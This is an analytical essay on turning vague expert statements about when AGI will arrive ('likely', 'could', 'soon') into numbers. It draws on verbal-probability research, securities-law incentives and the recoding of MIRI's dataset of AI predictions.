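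Two messages still reduce the listener's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, or by 63 percent, but she has to know which way the speaker is biased. For a speaker who wants AGI to seem nearer, "soon" covers 70 percent of the scale. For one with an equal bias in the other direction, the split moves to 0.7, and "soon" covers only 30 percent. "AGI is coming soon" is therefore much stronger evidence from a sceptic with a reputation to defend than from someone who is raising money. A safety researcher who thinks that governments prepare too little may also want them to believe AGI is nearer than it is.

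Crawford and Sobel's model limits how much a listener can learn from a biased speaker, but the speaker can still use any words. A company head can say "by the end of the year", and a listener who knows his bias may learn no more from it than from "soon". The model is therefore a better reason to distrust precise dates from interested speakers than to expect those speakers to avoid them. It also assumes that the speaker talks only once and never has to face the outcome. Real speakers make forecasts repeatedly, and a good record could make their exact numbers believable. In the model, a speaker with no bias could give believable exact numbers even without a record, so it can't explain why disinterested experts are vague.

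### Legal exposure

Company heads also have legal reasons to be careful about what they say. Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration statement. If that document contains a materially false or misleading statement, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become a false statement just because it proves wrong. But an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. A company that wrote "we believe AGI will arrive by 2028" might have to explain in court what its own researchers had been telling its directors.

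Under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings. This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, though courts may still protect a forecast in an offering if specific warnings accompany it. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague optimism because they reason that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A company about to sell shares for the first time therefore has a good legal reason to say "AI could transform science" rather than give a date.

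The rules also affect what executives say elsewhere, because regulators may treat an interview that stirs up interest in a company's shares as an improper offer to sell them. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 share offering, Google responded by adding the whole interview to its prospectus.

Anthropic is the obvious test case because it said publicly in 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the sale as an initial public offering, so the 1995 protection doesn't apply to its forecasts. Nolan quotes warnings from the filing that advanced AI "could pose" catastrophic or existential risks and that models might act harmfully without human intervention, but neither warning gives a date. On the web page for its offering, Anthropic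 highlights a passage from its founders' letter that says AI "could rapidly accelerate scientific innovation" if managed well, also without a date.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten main points from the filing, and none is a date for powerful AI. One is that, by his account, Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI improve itself, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it can't. An investor would want to know when Anthropic expects to achieve this.

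Either legal caution or salesmanship could explain the change of tone between 2025 and the offering. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company and is playing down the danger. Securities law can't explain most of the vagueness in public debate. Hinton and Mitchell aren't selling shares, and Altman wrote "few thousand days" in a personal essay rather than a prospectus.

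### Refusing on principle

Some people think that giving a date would make their views less accurate. Yudkowsky is the best-known example. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) he called naming particular years a harmful mental habit, and worried that any probabilities he stated would be worse than the intuitions behind them. He was responding to Cotra's model, which estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain and biological evolution. Yudkowsky considered these comparisons baseless, and thought it better to say "I don't know" than to produce a median from false premises. He has also told people to stop trading timelines as if they were star signs, and complains that they now trade made-up probabilities of doom instead.

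The concern about false precision is reasonable. A median forecast of 2052 for AGI looks like the result of a measurement, and people may give it more weight than the assumptions behind it deserve. But studies of geopolitical forecasters have found that their finer distinctions in probability carry information, though their questions resolved within months or a few years.

A more radical view is that no one can honestly give a median. A 2025 online poll asked for a median year for AGI, up to 275 years ahead. One respondent said they had no idea how to choose one, so they generated two random numbers between 1 and 275. They got 133 and 58, which correspond to the years 2158 and 2083. They saw no reason to prefer either year, or to think that their own guess would be better. They also cited the physicist David Deutsch's argument that we cannot predict the content of knowledge we don't yet have.

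The random numbers don't quite show this. Someone who considered all 275 years equally likely would still have a median, 2163, however much the individual draws varied. The respondent could fairly object to the range, because the poll's author chose 275 years, and a range of a thousand years would have put the median in the 2520s. Someone with no idea when AGI will arrive has no basis for choosing between those ranges. As for Deutsch's argument, predicting that someone will solve a problem is easier than predicting the solution, just as one can give odds on a football match without knowing who will score.

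The respondent had no median estimate but was confident about the next ten years, putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 0.01 percent. Spreading the probability evenly over 275 years would make it 3.6 percent, at least 360 times as much. A person can thus honestly refuse to give one point on the distribution and still give another, and this respondent's forecast was more informative than most of the public statements by company heads.

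One critic told Yudkowsky that he had not simply said "I don't know", because he had argued hard against medians around 2050 and hardly ever against very short timelines. He had also tweeted about children not living to see kindergarten, which the critic took to imply a date of about 2028. The critic thought these remarks together suggested a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI capable of destroying humanity. The critic considered it about as likely as not that such AI would come after 2037. In that case, Cotra's published forecast would have been better than Yudkowsky's unstated one, but only she would have given people a number to mock.

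In 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. But his attack on Cotra's argument for 2052 didn't commit him to another date, since someone can think her reasons are worthless and have no view about whether AGI will come earlier or later. He did go further, and said that if people insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long. This puts his median before 2052 but doesn't show how much earlier.

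The critic also mentioned a bet with exact terms, but it doesn't show how likely Yudkowsky thought disaster was. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky valued money now and money in 2030 equally, the bet would make financial sense for him only if he thought the chance of disaster was at least 50 percent. But the bet is also a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5 percent interest a year above inflation. Someone who would gladly borrow at that rate could accept the bet while thinking the world was almost certain to survive.

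## What words such as "likely" and "soon" mean in numbers

Bets like Yudkowsky's are rare. Most experts who give no probability use a word instead, such as "likely" or "could", which researchers call a verbal probability. Many also replace the date with a word such as "soon". A coder must decide what numbers these words stand for. Psychologists and intelligence agencies have studied verbal probabilities since the 1960s, mostly by showing people a word and asking for a percentage. People agree fairly well on what "likely" means, but poorly on "possible" and "could". Hardly anyone has measured what numbers people attach to the time words that experts use about AGI.

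### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the same wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

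Kent told this story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, where he proposed a fixed scale. "Almost certain" would mean 93 percent, give or take 6, and "probable" 75 percent, give or take 12. "Probably not" (30 percent, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7 percent, give or take 5) came below "chances about even". He had first tried eleven phrases, but decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" objected even to five phrases because they thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

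David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article, tested how far intelligence staff already agreed on what such expressions meant. Wark asked 240 analysts and 63 policy officers to match expressions to percentages in steps of ten. He counted a consensus if at least 70 percent of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. For "likely", the most common answer was 70 percent, and 83 percent of analysts chose something close to it. "Serious possibility" failed the test, with only 49 percent of analysts near the most common answer. Policy officers tended to give lower numbers than analysts, which fits Kent's experience with the State Department and suggests that writers may intend a higher probability than their readers understand.

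### How readers understand "likely"

Some organisations now use official scales like Kent's. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, "likely" means a probability above 66 percent. For US intelligence agencies, it means 55 to 80 percent. A 90 percent chance is therefore "likely" on the IPCC scale but too high for "likely" on the intelligence agencies' scale.

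Readers don't reliably follow these definitions, even when they can look them up. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested people in 24 countries (more than 10,000 people, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma). Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and said what probabilities they thought the IPCC meant. One group had a link to the official definitions but opened it only about one time in eight, and its answers matched the definitions 27 percent of the time. When the numbers appeared in brackets beside the words, agreement rose to 40 percent.

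In a similar experiment, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019, *Verbal probabilities*) showed 924 people, about half of them Australian, sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Among those who saw only the words, 59 percent of best estimates fell within the official range, compared with 82 percent among those who also saw the range in brackets. Across all the groups, "likely" averaged 73 percent with a standard deviation of 13 points, so most answers lay between about 60 and 86 percent. When participants judged the word on its own, the average was 75 percent. Answers for "unlikely" varied much more, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

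However, the average for "likely" is not always near 73 percent. In an earlier study by Budescu's team, cited by Wintle and colleagues, readers of climate statements put "likely" at only 54 percent on average and "unlikely" at 44. The wording of the definitions may explain part of the gap, because people give answers further from 50 percent when a scale says "66 to 100 percent" than when it says "more than 66 percent". The polling company YouGov found that half of its respondents would call a 50 percent chance "likely", while 17 percent would call it "unlikely". A coder who treats "likely" as more than 50 percent is following ordinary usage, but some speakers also use the word for lower chances.

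How people read a probability word also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, describes experiments in which participants read the same word as a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. Budescu's team found that people's readings of climate statements varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change, though Wintle and colleagues found that politics had no such effect on readers' best estimates from intelligence reports. Nobody seems to have tested this with statements about AGI. If beliefs have the same effect there, a coder who expects AGI soon will read "likely by 2035" as a higher probability than a sceptical coder does.

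### "Possible", "plausible" and "could"

People agree much less about weaker words. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that answers to an online quiz with over 5,000 participants varied most for "realistic possibility", which British intelligence analysts officially use to mean a 40 to 50 percent chance. When Kucharski asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, the answers split almost evenly.

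The table compares Wark's results for analysts with later figures. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives human averages that combine ratings from several older studies. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) gives averages from a synthesis of 20 studies. The ranges in *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* (Tetlock, 2016) are weaker evidence because they appear on a slide that doesn't explain how they were obtained.

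| Word | Most common answer in Wark's survey | Analysts within 10 points of it | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 70% | 83% | Average 73% (Wintle and colleagues) |
| Might | 50% | 66% | 9% to 64% (Tetlock) |
| Could | 50% | 60% | 2% to 56% (Tetlock); average 47% for "could be" (Duan and colleagues) |
| Possible or possibly | 50% | 53% | Average 37% (Petridis and colleagues), 42% (*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*) or 46% (Duan and colleagues) |
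| Plausible | Not asked | Not asked | None |

According to Petridis and colleagues, people split into two groups on what "possible" means, one answering near zero and the other near 50 percent, so the averages of a little under 50 are a poor guide to its meaning. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* gives a range of 17 to 89 percent. Even an answer of 50 is ambiguous, because Wark recorded a respondent who marked a range by its midpoint. An answer of 50 can therefore mean either an even chance or everything from 10 to 90 percent.

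Wark, Wintle and colleagues, and Petridis and colleagues did not include "plausible" in their lists. The best guide to its meaning may be a number from the speaker, as when Erdil put about 30 percent on an outcome he called plausible. That figure helps in interpreting Erdil's other statements, but is of little use for anyone else's.

"Could" sets almost no lower limit on a probability because it is true of anything that isn't impossible. In Kent's example of a race with ten horses, even the one with three legs could win. A speaker who gives AGI a 1 percent chance by 2030 and a speaker who gives it 60 percent can both truthfully say that it could arrive by then. The word does suggest an upper limit, since someone who thought AGI 90 percent likely would normally choose a stronger one, but only weakly when the speaker has a reason to be cautious. Kent therefore wanted analysts to keep "possible",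 "could", "may" and "might" for when they couldn't estimate the odds at all. He banned additions such as "serious", which make these words seem to indicate odds when they don't.

"Could" can also describe an ability rather than a chance. Kent noted that saying "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar might mean only that they had the means to build it. Likewise, "we could build AGI by 2030" may mean that the engineering is feasible if someone pays for it.

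There is some evidence that people use "possible" for extreme outcomes. Juanchich and colleagues describe experiments in which participants saw a range of outcomes and completed a sentence about what was possible. They most often picked an outcome at the end of the range. If speakers do the same with dates, someone who says "AGI could arrive by 2028" may be giving the earliest date they take seriously, not one near their median.

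### How language models read these words

Language models have learned roughly the same scale from human writing. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave estimates that matched people's for some words but not others. In 2026 Petridis and colleagues prompted 19 newer models, up to GPT-5.5, to assign a probability to each of eleven expressions, ten times each. Taken together, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but usually gave somewhat higher numbers. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for the models and 37 percent for people.

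Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to match it, and later asked the model to turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, a larger error than they would have made by answering 50 every time.

A model can also give the same word a higher probability when it accompanies a statement the model treats as true, according to work by Belem and others that Petridis and colleagues cite. People do this too, but much less. Petridis and colleagues tested isolated words, so their results don't show how a model would read "AGI is likely by 2035".

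Duan and colleagues measured what such words mean by having models answer questions in mathematics, science and medicine and state their confidence in words. They then worked out which number for each word best predicted whether the answers were right. Researchers could in principle do the same for a human expert with a long record of checkable forecasts, but no expert has such a record for AGI.

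### "Soon", "within decades" and "a few thousand days"

The time span that a vague time word covers depends heavily on the event. Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985) pointed out in *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials* that "just" covers a much shorter time in "John has just smoked a cigarette" than in "John has just married". Their examples also include "soon", and later researchers credit them with the idea that the span depends on how long an event usually lasts and how often it happens.

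Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) measured how people apply vague time words to past events in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*. For each of six events, from brushing one's teeth to getting married, one hundred people rated sentences such as "Tom had his birthday recently", with the true date given. According to the formula fitted to these ratings, "recently" drops to half of full agreement after about two hours for brushing one's teeth and after seven or eight months, about 2,500 times as long, for getting married.

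No study appears to have measured how long people take "soon" to mean for an event that has never happened, and AGI has no usual length or frequency to judge it by. Someone who thinks of AGI as a product launch may take "soon" to mean months, while someone who compares it to the Industrial Revolution may take it to include twenty years. "Within decades" also seems to be unmeasured. The plural suggests that the speaker allows for at least twenty years, but it gives no latest date.

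Phrases that contain a number word are a little easier to convert into numbers. Wark asked about "next few years", and only 7 percent of respondents refused to define it. The most common answer was two to five years (34 percent), followed by two to four (30 percent) and two to three (19 percent). Nobody seems to have tested Altman's "a few thousand days". For "few" alone, the most common answer in Wark's survey was two to four, though 28 percent refused to give one. If Altman's phrase means two to four thousand days, his range for superintelligence would end in September 2035. This is only a rough guide, since it applies definitions given by intelligence staff in the 1960s to a phrase that Altman may have chosen for effect.

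A coder can interpret a phrase more accurately by studying how the particular speaker uses it. Cao and Schuster, in *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions*, showed 60 people a man in an airport queue beside a sign with the waiting time. Half of them heard him say "for a bit" when the sign gave 30 minutes, and the other half heard "for a while". Each group then expected him to use the same phrase for similar waits. Likewise, if an expert has once said "soon" and given a year, that year is a clue to what the expert means by "soon" elsewhere.

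### Speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

People tend to choose words when they tell others how probable something is, but want numbers when others tell them. Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, called this the preference paradox. The two preferences are compatible. A speaker may prefer a word partly because she feels it honestly conveys how unsure she is, while a listener who has to act on the forecast needs to weigh it against other risks. The people who make AGI forecasts and the people who use them therefore want the forecasts in different forms.

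Experts on AGI could keep words such as "likely" and put a number after each one. Wintle and colleagues report that the head of a Canadian intelligence unit had his analysts do this from 2004 to 2011, using numbers out of ten. The analysts resisted at first, partly because the numbers looked like the results of a calculation, but they later got used to them. Budescu (2016) proposed a similar practice for the IPCC, whose authors could write "Likely (65%–75%)" when their evidence justified a narrower range than the standard one.

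### How much accuracy coarse words lose

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether forecasters can tell a 60 percent chance from a 70 percent one. If they cannot, using words instead of percentages loses little. The researchers took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, rounded the percentages into the broad bins that common expressions imply, including those recommended to US intelligence analysts, and checked whether the forecasts became less accurate.

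One way to test whether rounding forecasts loses information is to compare their Brier scores, a standard measure of accuracy, before and after rounding. The version on Tetlock's slides squares the gap between forecast and outcome for both "yes" and "no" and adds the two, so zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Suppose a forecaster gives 58 percent to a hundred events and 78 percent to another hundred, and that 58 of the first group and 78 of the second happen. Her average score is 0.415. The US intelligence scale calls both forecasts "likely", and replacing them with the middle of that range, 67.5 percent, worsens her score by about 5 percent, to 0.435. But if 68 events in each group had happened, her finer distinction would have carried no information, and rounding would have improved her score from 0.455 to 0.435.

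Friedman and colleagues found that rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the distinctions it removed were informative. Their test probably understates how much accuracy is lost when people use words instead of numbers, because they knew which bin each forecast belonged in. A reader of "likely" also has to guess which bin the speaker meant.

One objection is that the tournament's questions are a poor model for AGI, because they were short-range and forecasters could learn from the results. Friedman and colleagues report that the loss didn't depend on short time horizons, but even a long horizon in a tournament is short compared with AGI timelines. Tetlock's slides present it as an achievement that the best teams were as accurate at 400 days as regular forecasters were at 150. An expert who gives AGI a 60 percent chance by 2040 rather than 70 has had no such results to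 learn from, and nobody knows whether the difference means anything.

The study therefore doesn't show that AGI forecasters should state their probabilities to the nearest percent. But the objection doesn't justify using "could" either, since the word covers everything from 2 to 56 percent. Even if experts can distinguish only three or four levels of confidence in AGI by 2040, a range that wide leaves out most of what they know.

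### "Likely within ten years" in numbers

Suppose an expert says on 1 January 2027 that AGI is "likely within ten years". We can code "likely" with the average that Wintle and colleagues found, 73 percent, and with values one standard deviation below and above it. To get from there to a median date we also need to assume how the probability is spread over time. The simplest assumption is that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year in which it hasn't yet arrived. If p is the probability of AGI within ten years, then

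years until the median = 10 × ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Reading of "likely" | AGI by 1 January 2037 | Later or never | Chance per year | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 40% | 8.8% | July 2034 |
| Middle | 73% | 27% | 12.3% | April 2032 |
| High | 86% | 14% | 17.8% | July 2030 |

The choice of reading alone moves the median by four years. The true spread is probably wider, because some participants had seen the official range for "likely" before they answered. With the 54 percent from the earlier climate study, the median would be December 2035. Still, the median falls before 2037 under all four readings, and this doesn't depend on the assumption about yearly chances.

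If the expert had said that AGI "could" arrive within ten years, Tetlock's range of 2 to 56 percent would put the median arrival date anywhere from June 2035 to about 2370.

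## Turning statements into dates by hand

To compare many experts' predictions, a coder needs a rule that turns every statement into the same kind of number, including statements that give only a deadline or only an earliest date. The best-documented attempt began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI and was called the Singularity Institute at the time. The coders released their rules and data in 2012. Others have since recoded the same statements, getting median dates up to seven years later than the original ones, and found that one of the original conclusions rested on a mistake.

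### 257 predictions and 95 timelines

For MIRI, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) sorted such predictions into four types. A timeline gives a date for a milestone. A scenario describes what would follow if some condition held, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI were cheap and easy to copy. A plan names a method that is supposed to work, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it. The fourth type covers general claims about the field, including arguments that AI is impossible.

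Only 95 of the 257 predictions gave a timeline for human-level AI, and most of these needed interpretation. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong (2012) wrote that they could be "construed" as timelines and stressed that word, because very few people had named a year and given it a 50 percent chance. Some had given ranges. Others had predicted childlike AI or superintelligence, and a few entries were surveys of several experts.

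People who thought AI impossible gave no date, so the list omits them. In the early days of computing, sceptics tended to say that machines would never think. Later sceptics more often said that AI was a century or two away, which a coder can plot. The list therefore has no prediction from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away, even though many people then expected it to take longer or never happen. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong called the apparent increase in very long timelines "something of an artefact".

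### One date for each statement

Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced each of the 95 timelines to a single year, which he treated as the speaker's median date for human-level AI. The table gives his rules, with invented examples that assume the statement was made in 2012.

| What the speaker gave | Year Armstrong took | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A range | The midpoint, rounded down | "Between 2030 and 2045" becomes 2037 |
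| A year with a 50 percent chance | That year | "A 50 percent chance by 2040" becomes 2040 |
| Several experts' opinions | The median expert's year | 2025, 2040 and 2090 become 2040 |
| A date for partial AI or superintelligence only | That date | "Superintelligence by 2050" becomes 2050 |
| "Within thirty years" or "during this century" | His judgement, after reading extracts from the source | "Within thirty years" becomes 2027 or 2042 |

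Apart from midpoints, he never chose a year that the speaker hadn't given. This makes the coding easy to check, but the result may be far from the speaker's median. One example is the invented forecaster who gives AGI a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027 and a 90 percent chance by the end of 2067. If she had said only "between 2027 and 2067", the midpoint rule would have given 2047, fifteen years after her median. Arrival distributions usually have a long tail of late years, so the midpoint of a wide range tends to be later than the median.

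The rule for partial AI and superintelligence has a similar weakness. Armstrong didn't correct these dates because the list had few predictions of subhuman AI and about as many of superhuman AI. If the errors are about the same size, they may roughly cancel in an average over the whole list, but they don't cancel for any one speaker. Someone who predicts superintelligence by 2050 probably expects human-level AI earlier, so 2050 is probably too late as her date for human-level AI.

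The hardest choice was how to read phrases like "within 30 years". Suppose four people speak in 2026 and predict that AGI will arrive "within 30 years", "not before 2040", "about 2045" and "by 2100". A coder who follows Armstrong and keeps to the dates people give can use 2040, 2045 and 2100 as they stand. But "within 30 years" could be a range from 2026 to 2056, with a midpoint of 2041, or a deadline of 2056. The median of four dates is halfway between the middle two, so the group median is 2043 if the coder uses the midpoint and 2050.5 if she uses the deadline, a difference of seven and a half years.

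The coder faces the same choice with "by 2100", but it doesn't affect the median, because the midpoint of the range, 2063, is still the latest of the four dates. It does affect the mean: with "within 30 years" coded as 2041, coding "by 2100" as 2063 instead of 2100 lowers the mean from 2056.5 to about 2047.

Coding "not before 2040" as 2040 is the least defensible step, though 2040 is the only date the speaker gave. She said only that AGI won't arrive before then, so her median could be 2041 or 2200. Armstrong's list of rules doesn't mention statements of this kind.

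He was open about the weaknesses of the method. In *AI timeline predictions* he described some of his choices as "somewhat arbitrary" and expected that biases had crept in. When Armstrong released the data, he included a second version without his median dates and invited readers to estimate their own. He asked them to use that version, to settle their criteria in advance and to report whether their dates were close to his. A coder who has already seen "2041" next to a statement will find it hard to judge the statement afresh. (The list also included a prediction he had made himself in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert's and said he no longer stood by it.)

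### What the single dates seemed to show

Armstrong and Sotala found that the experts' dates often differed by fifty years, and that seven of the 95 dates fell after 2100. They also used the data to test two popular ideas about AI forecasters.

The Maes-Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the person would live for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 percent, gave a date within five years of the person's expected death, so they rejected the law.

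The other idea is that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. A date that close makes a forecaster's work seem important, but the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can prove it wrong. Armstrong and Sotala's data gave this idea some support. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). Charts of the two groups looked almost identical, and both resembled a chart of 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped, and concluded that recent predictions might well suffer from the same biases as the failed ones.

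They called the cluster around twenty years weak evidence, and the percentages make it look stronger than it is. Armstrong reported in *AI timeline predictions* that the stereotype he started with, 20 to 30 years, didn't quite fit the predictions, but a window of 15 to 25 years did. A window chosen after looking at the data will usually contain more predictions than one chosen beforehand.

The coding rules could also have moved predictions into or out of the window. "Within 20 years" falls inside it if coded as a deadline (20 years) but outside if coded as a range (10 years). The reverse is true of "within 40 years" (40 or 20 years), while "within 30 years" falls outside either way (30 or 15 years). Armstrong and Sotala did not say how many of the 34 predictions in the window depended on such a judgement.

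### Two dates instead of one

In 2015 the research project AI Impacts published an edited version of the list with a different coding rule. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the editors removed the results of large surveys, duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and some data whose collection seemed biased. They also added predictions that the original had missed. These changes reduced the list from 95 entries to 65. Under Armstrong's rules, the mean date moved from 2040 to 2046 and the median stayed at 2030.

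The new rule assigns each statement up to two dates. The minimum probable year, or minPY, is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not. The maximum improbable year, or maxIY, is the latest year in which it implies that AI is still less likely than not. "AI will not be here by 2080" has a maxIY of 2080 and no minPY. "AI will obviously exist before 3000 AD" has a minPY of 3000 and no maxIY. "AI will arrive in about 2045" has 2045 for both.

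Despite the "minimum" in its name, minPY is the latest year the speaker's median could be, because her probability may have passed 50 percent well before the year she mentioned. Similarly, maxIY is the earliest year her median could be.

| Coding rule | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's single date, original list | 2040 | 2030 |
| Armstrong's single date, edited list | 2046 | 2030 |
| minPY, edited list | 2067 | 2037 |
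| maxIY, edited list | 2067 | 2033 |

The choice of rule moved the median by three to seven years and the mean by 21 years. AI Impacts calls the means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates strongly influence them. In a list of 65 dates, changing one from 2040 to 3000 would add almost 15 years to the mean but might not change the median.

AI Impacts points out that Armstrong's rules could date "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same thing. The new rule corrects this by giving both statements the same minPY. But minPY depends on which year comes up in conversation. If someone who expects AI by 2020 is asked whether it will exist in 2060, she will say yes, and the coder will record 2060. AI Impacts therefore warns that people's actual 50 percent dates are earlier than its minPY curve shows.

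Three of the four statements from 2026 have a minPY, which is 2056 for "within 30 years", 2045 for "about 2045" and 2100 for "by 2100". The median minPY is 2056. Only two have a maxIY, which is 2040 for "not before 2040" and 2045 for "about 2045". The median maxIY is 2042.5.

The group's median needn't lie between 2042.5 and 2056, because the two figures describe different sets of speakers. The maxIY median leaves out the speakers who gave only a deadline, and the minPY median leaves out the one who gave only an earliest date. The same is true of the medians AI Impacts found, 2033 and 2037. Those two are close together partly because every statement like "about 2045" adds the same year to both lists, so the four-year gap doesn't show that the speakers agree or that their views are known to within four years.

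### A column misread as "expert"

The finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions came from misreading the spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that eight columns in the published data recorded how each person had reached the prediction, for example through a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. From the comments in the data, Grace inferred that "expert authority" meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts.

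Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used this column as their list of experts. It marks 62 predictions and leaves 33 unmarked, which match the numbers of experts and non-experts in their paper. Both agreed with Grace that the finding was based on an error.

An AI researcher who argued for a date could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Grace thought that Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, and Brad Darrach, who wrote about AI for *Life* magazine in 1970, were both in the wrong group. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups because the list contained several of their predictions. These repeated entries made up only a little over 10 percent of the data. Grace judged that the column matched real expertise fairly well, but not well enough to support a conclusion about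 experts.

In effect, the two charts compared, roughly, predictions with and without stated reasons. Grace doubted that their similarity meant much. Kurzweil, for example, gives about the same date whether or not he mentions trends in computer hardware.

Grace had no time to classify everyone again, and the nearest substitute was AI Impacts' existing division into people who work on AGI, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Armstrong calculated new figures for these groups, and Grace published them. The table compares these figures with the medians AI Impacts had found for statements made since 2000.

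| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead | Median minPY, statements since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups now look quite different, though they are small. AI Impacts counted 13 AGI researchers, so 54 percent of them is seven people. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that AGI researchers know more than other AI researchers. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, so AGI researchers may have had short timelines before they entered the field.

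Several other findings from 2012 don't depend on the column. The dates still disagree by decades, whoever counts as an expert. The evidence against the Maes-Garreau law, which says people predict AI will arrive near the end of their lives, also stands. AI Impacts strengthened that evidence by finding almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how far off they thought AI was. If the law held, older people would give much shorter timelines.

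The edited list still shows a cluster of predictions around twenty years, but a weaker one. Armstrong still saw a clear tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". That 15-year window holds 36 percent of the edited list, while a 10-year window held the same share of the original. Among AI researchers who don't work on AGI, almost as many dates were more than 75 years ahead as were 10 to 25 years ahead.

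The comparison with failed predictions was doubtful from the start, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. A 1970 forecast of AI by 2050, for example, was old but could not be in the failed group. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is not the same as comparing old ones with new ones.

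AI Impacts found that people making predictions before and after 2000 expected similar waits for AI. This similarity is not very surprising, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. But all six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. The AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the 1970s, and they gave later dates than those six, so the early optimists may not have been typical of their field.

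### Keeping the whole interval

A more cautious coder writes down every year that could be the speaker's median instead of choosing a single date. If "within 30 years" means that AGI will probably arrive by 2056, the median is between 2026 and 2056. If "not before 2040" means that AGI probably won't arrive before then, the median is 2040 or later, if there is one.

| Statement made in 2026 | Single date | minPY | maxIY | Interval containing the speaker's median |
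|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Within 30 years" | 2041 or 2056 | 2056 | None | 2026 to 2056 |
| "Not before 2040" | 2040 | None | 2040 | 2040 to never |
| "About 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "By 2100" | 2100 | 2100 | None | 2026 to 2100 |
| **Group median** | **2043 or 2050.5** | **2056** | **2042.5** | **2033 to 2078** |

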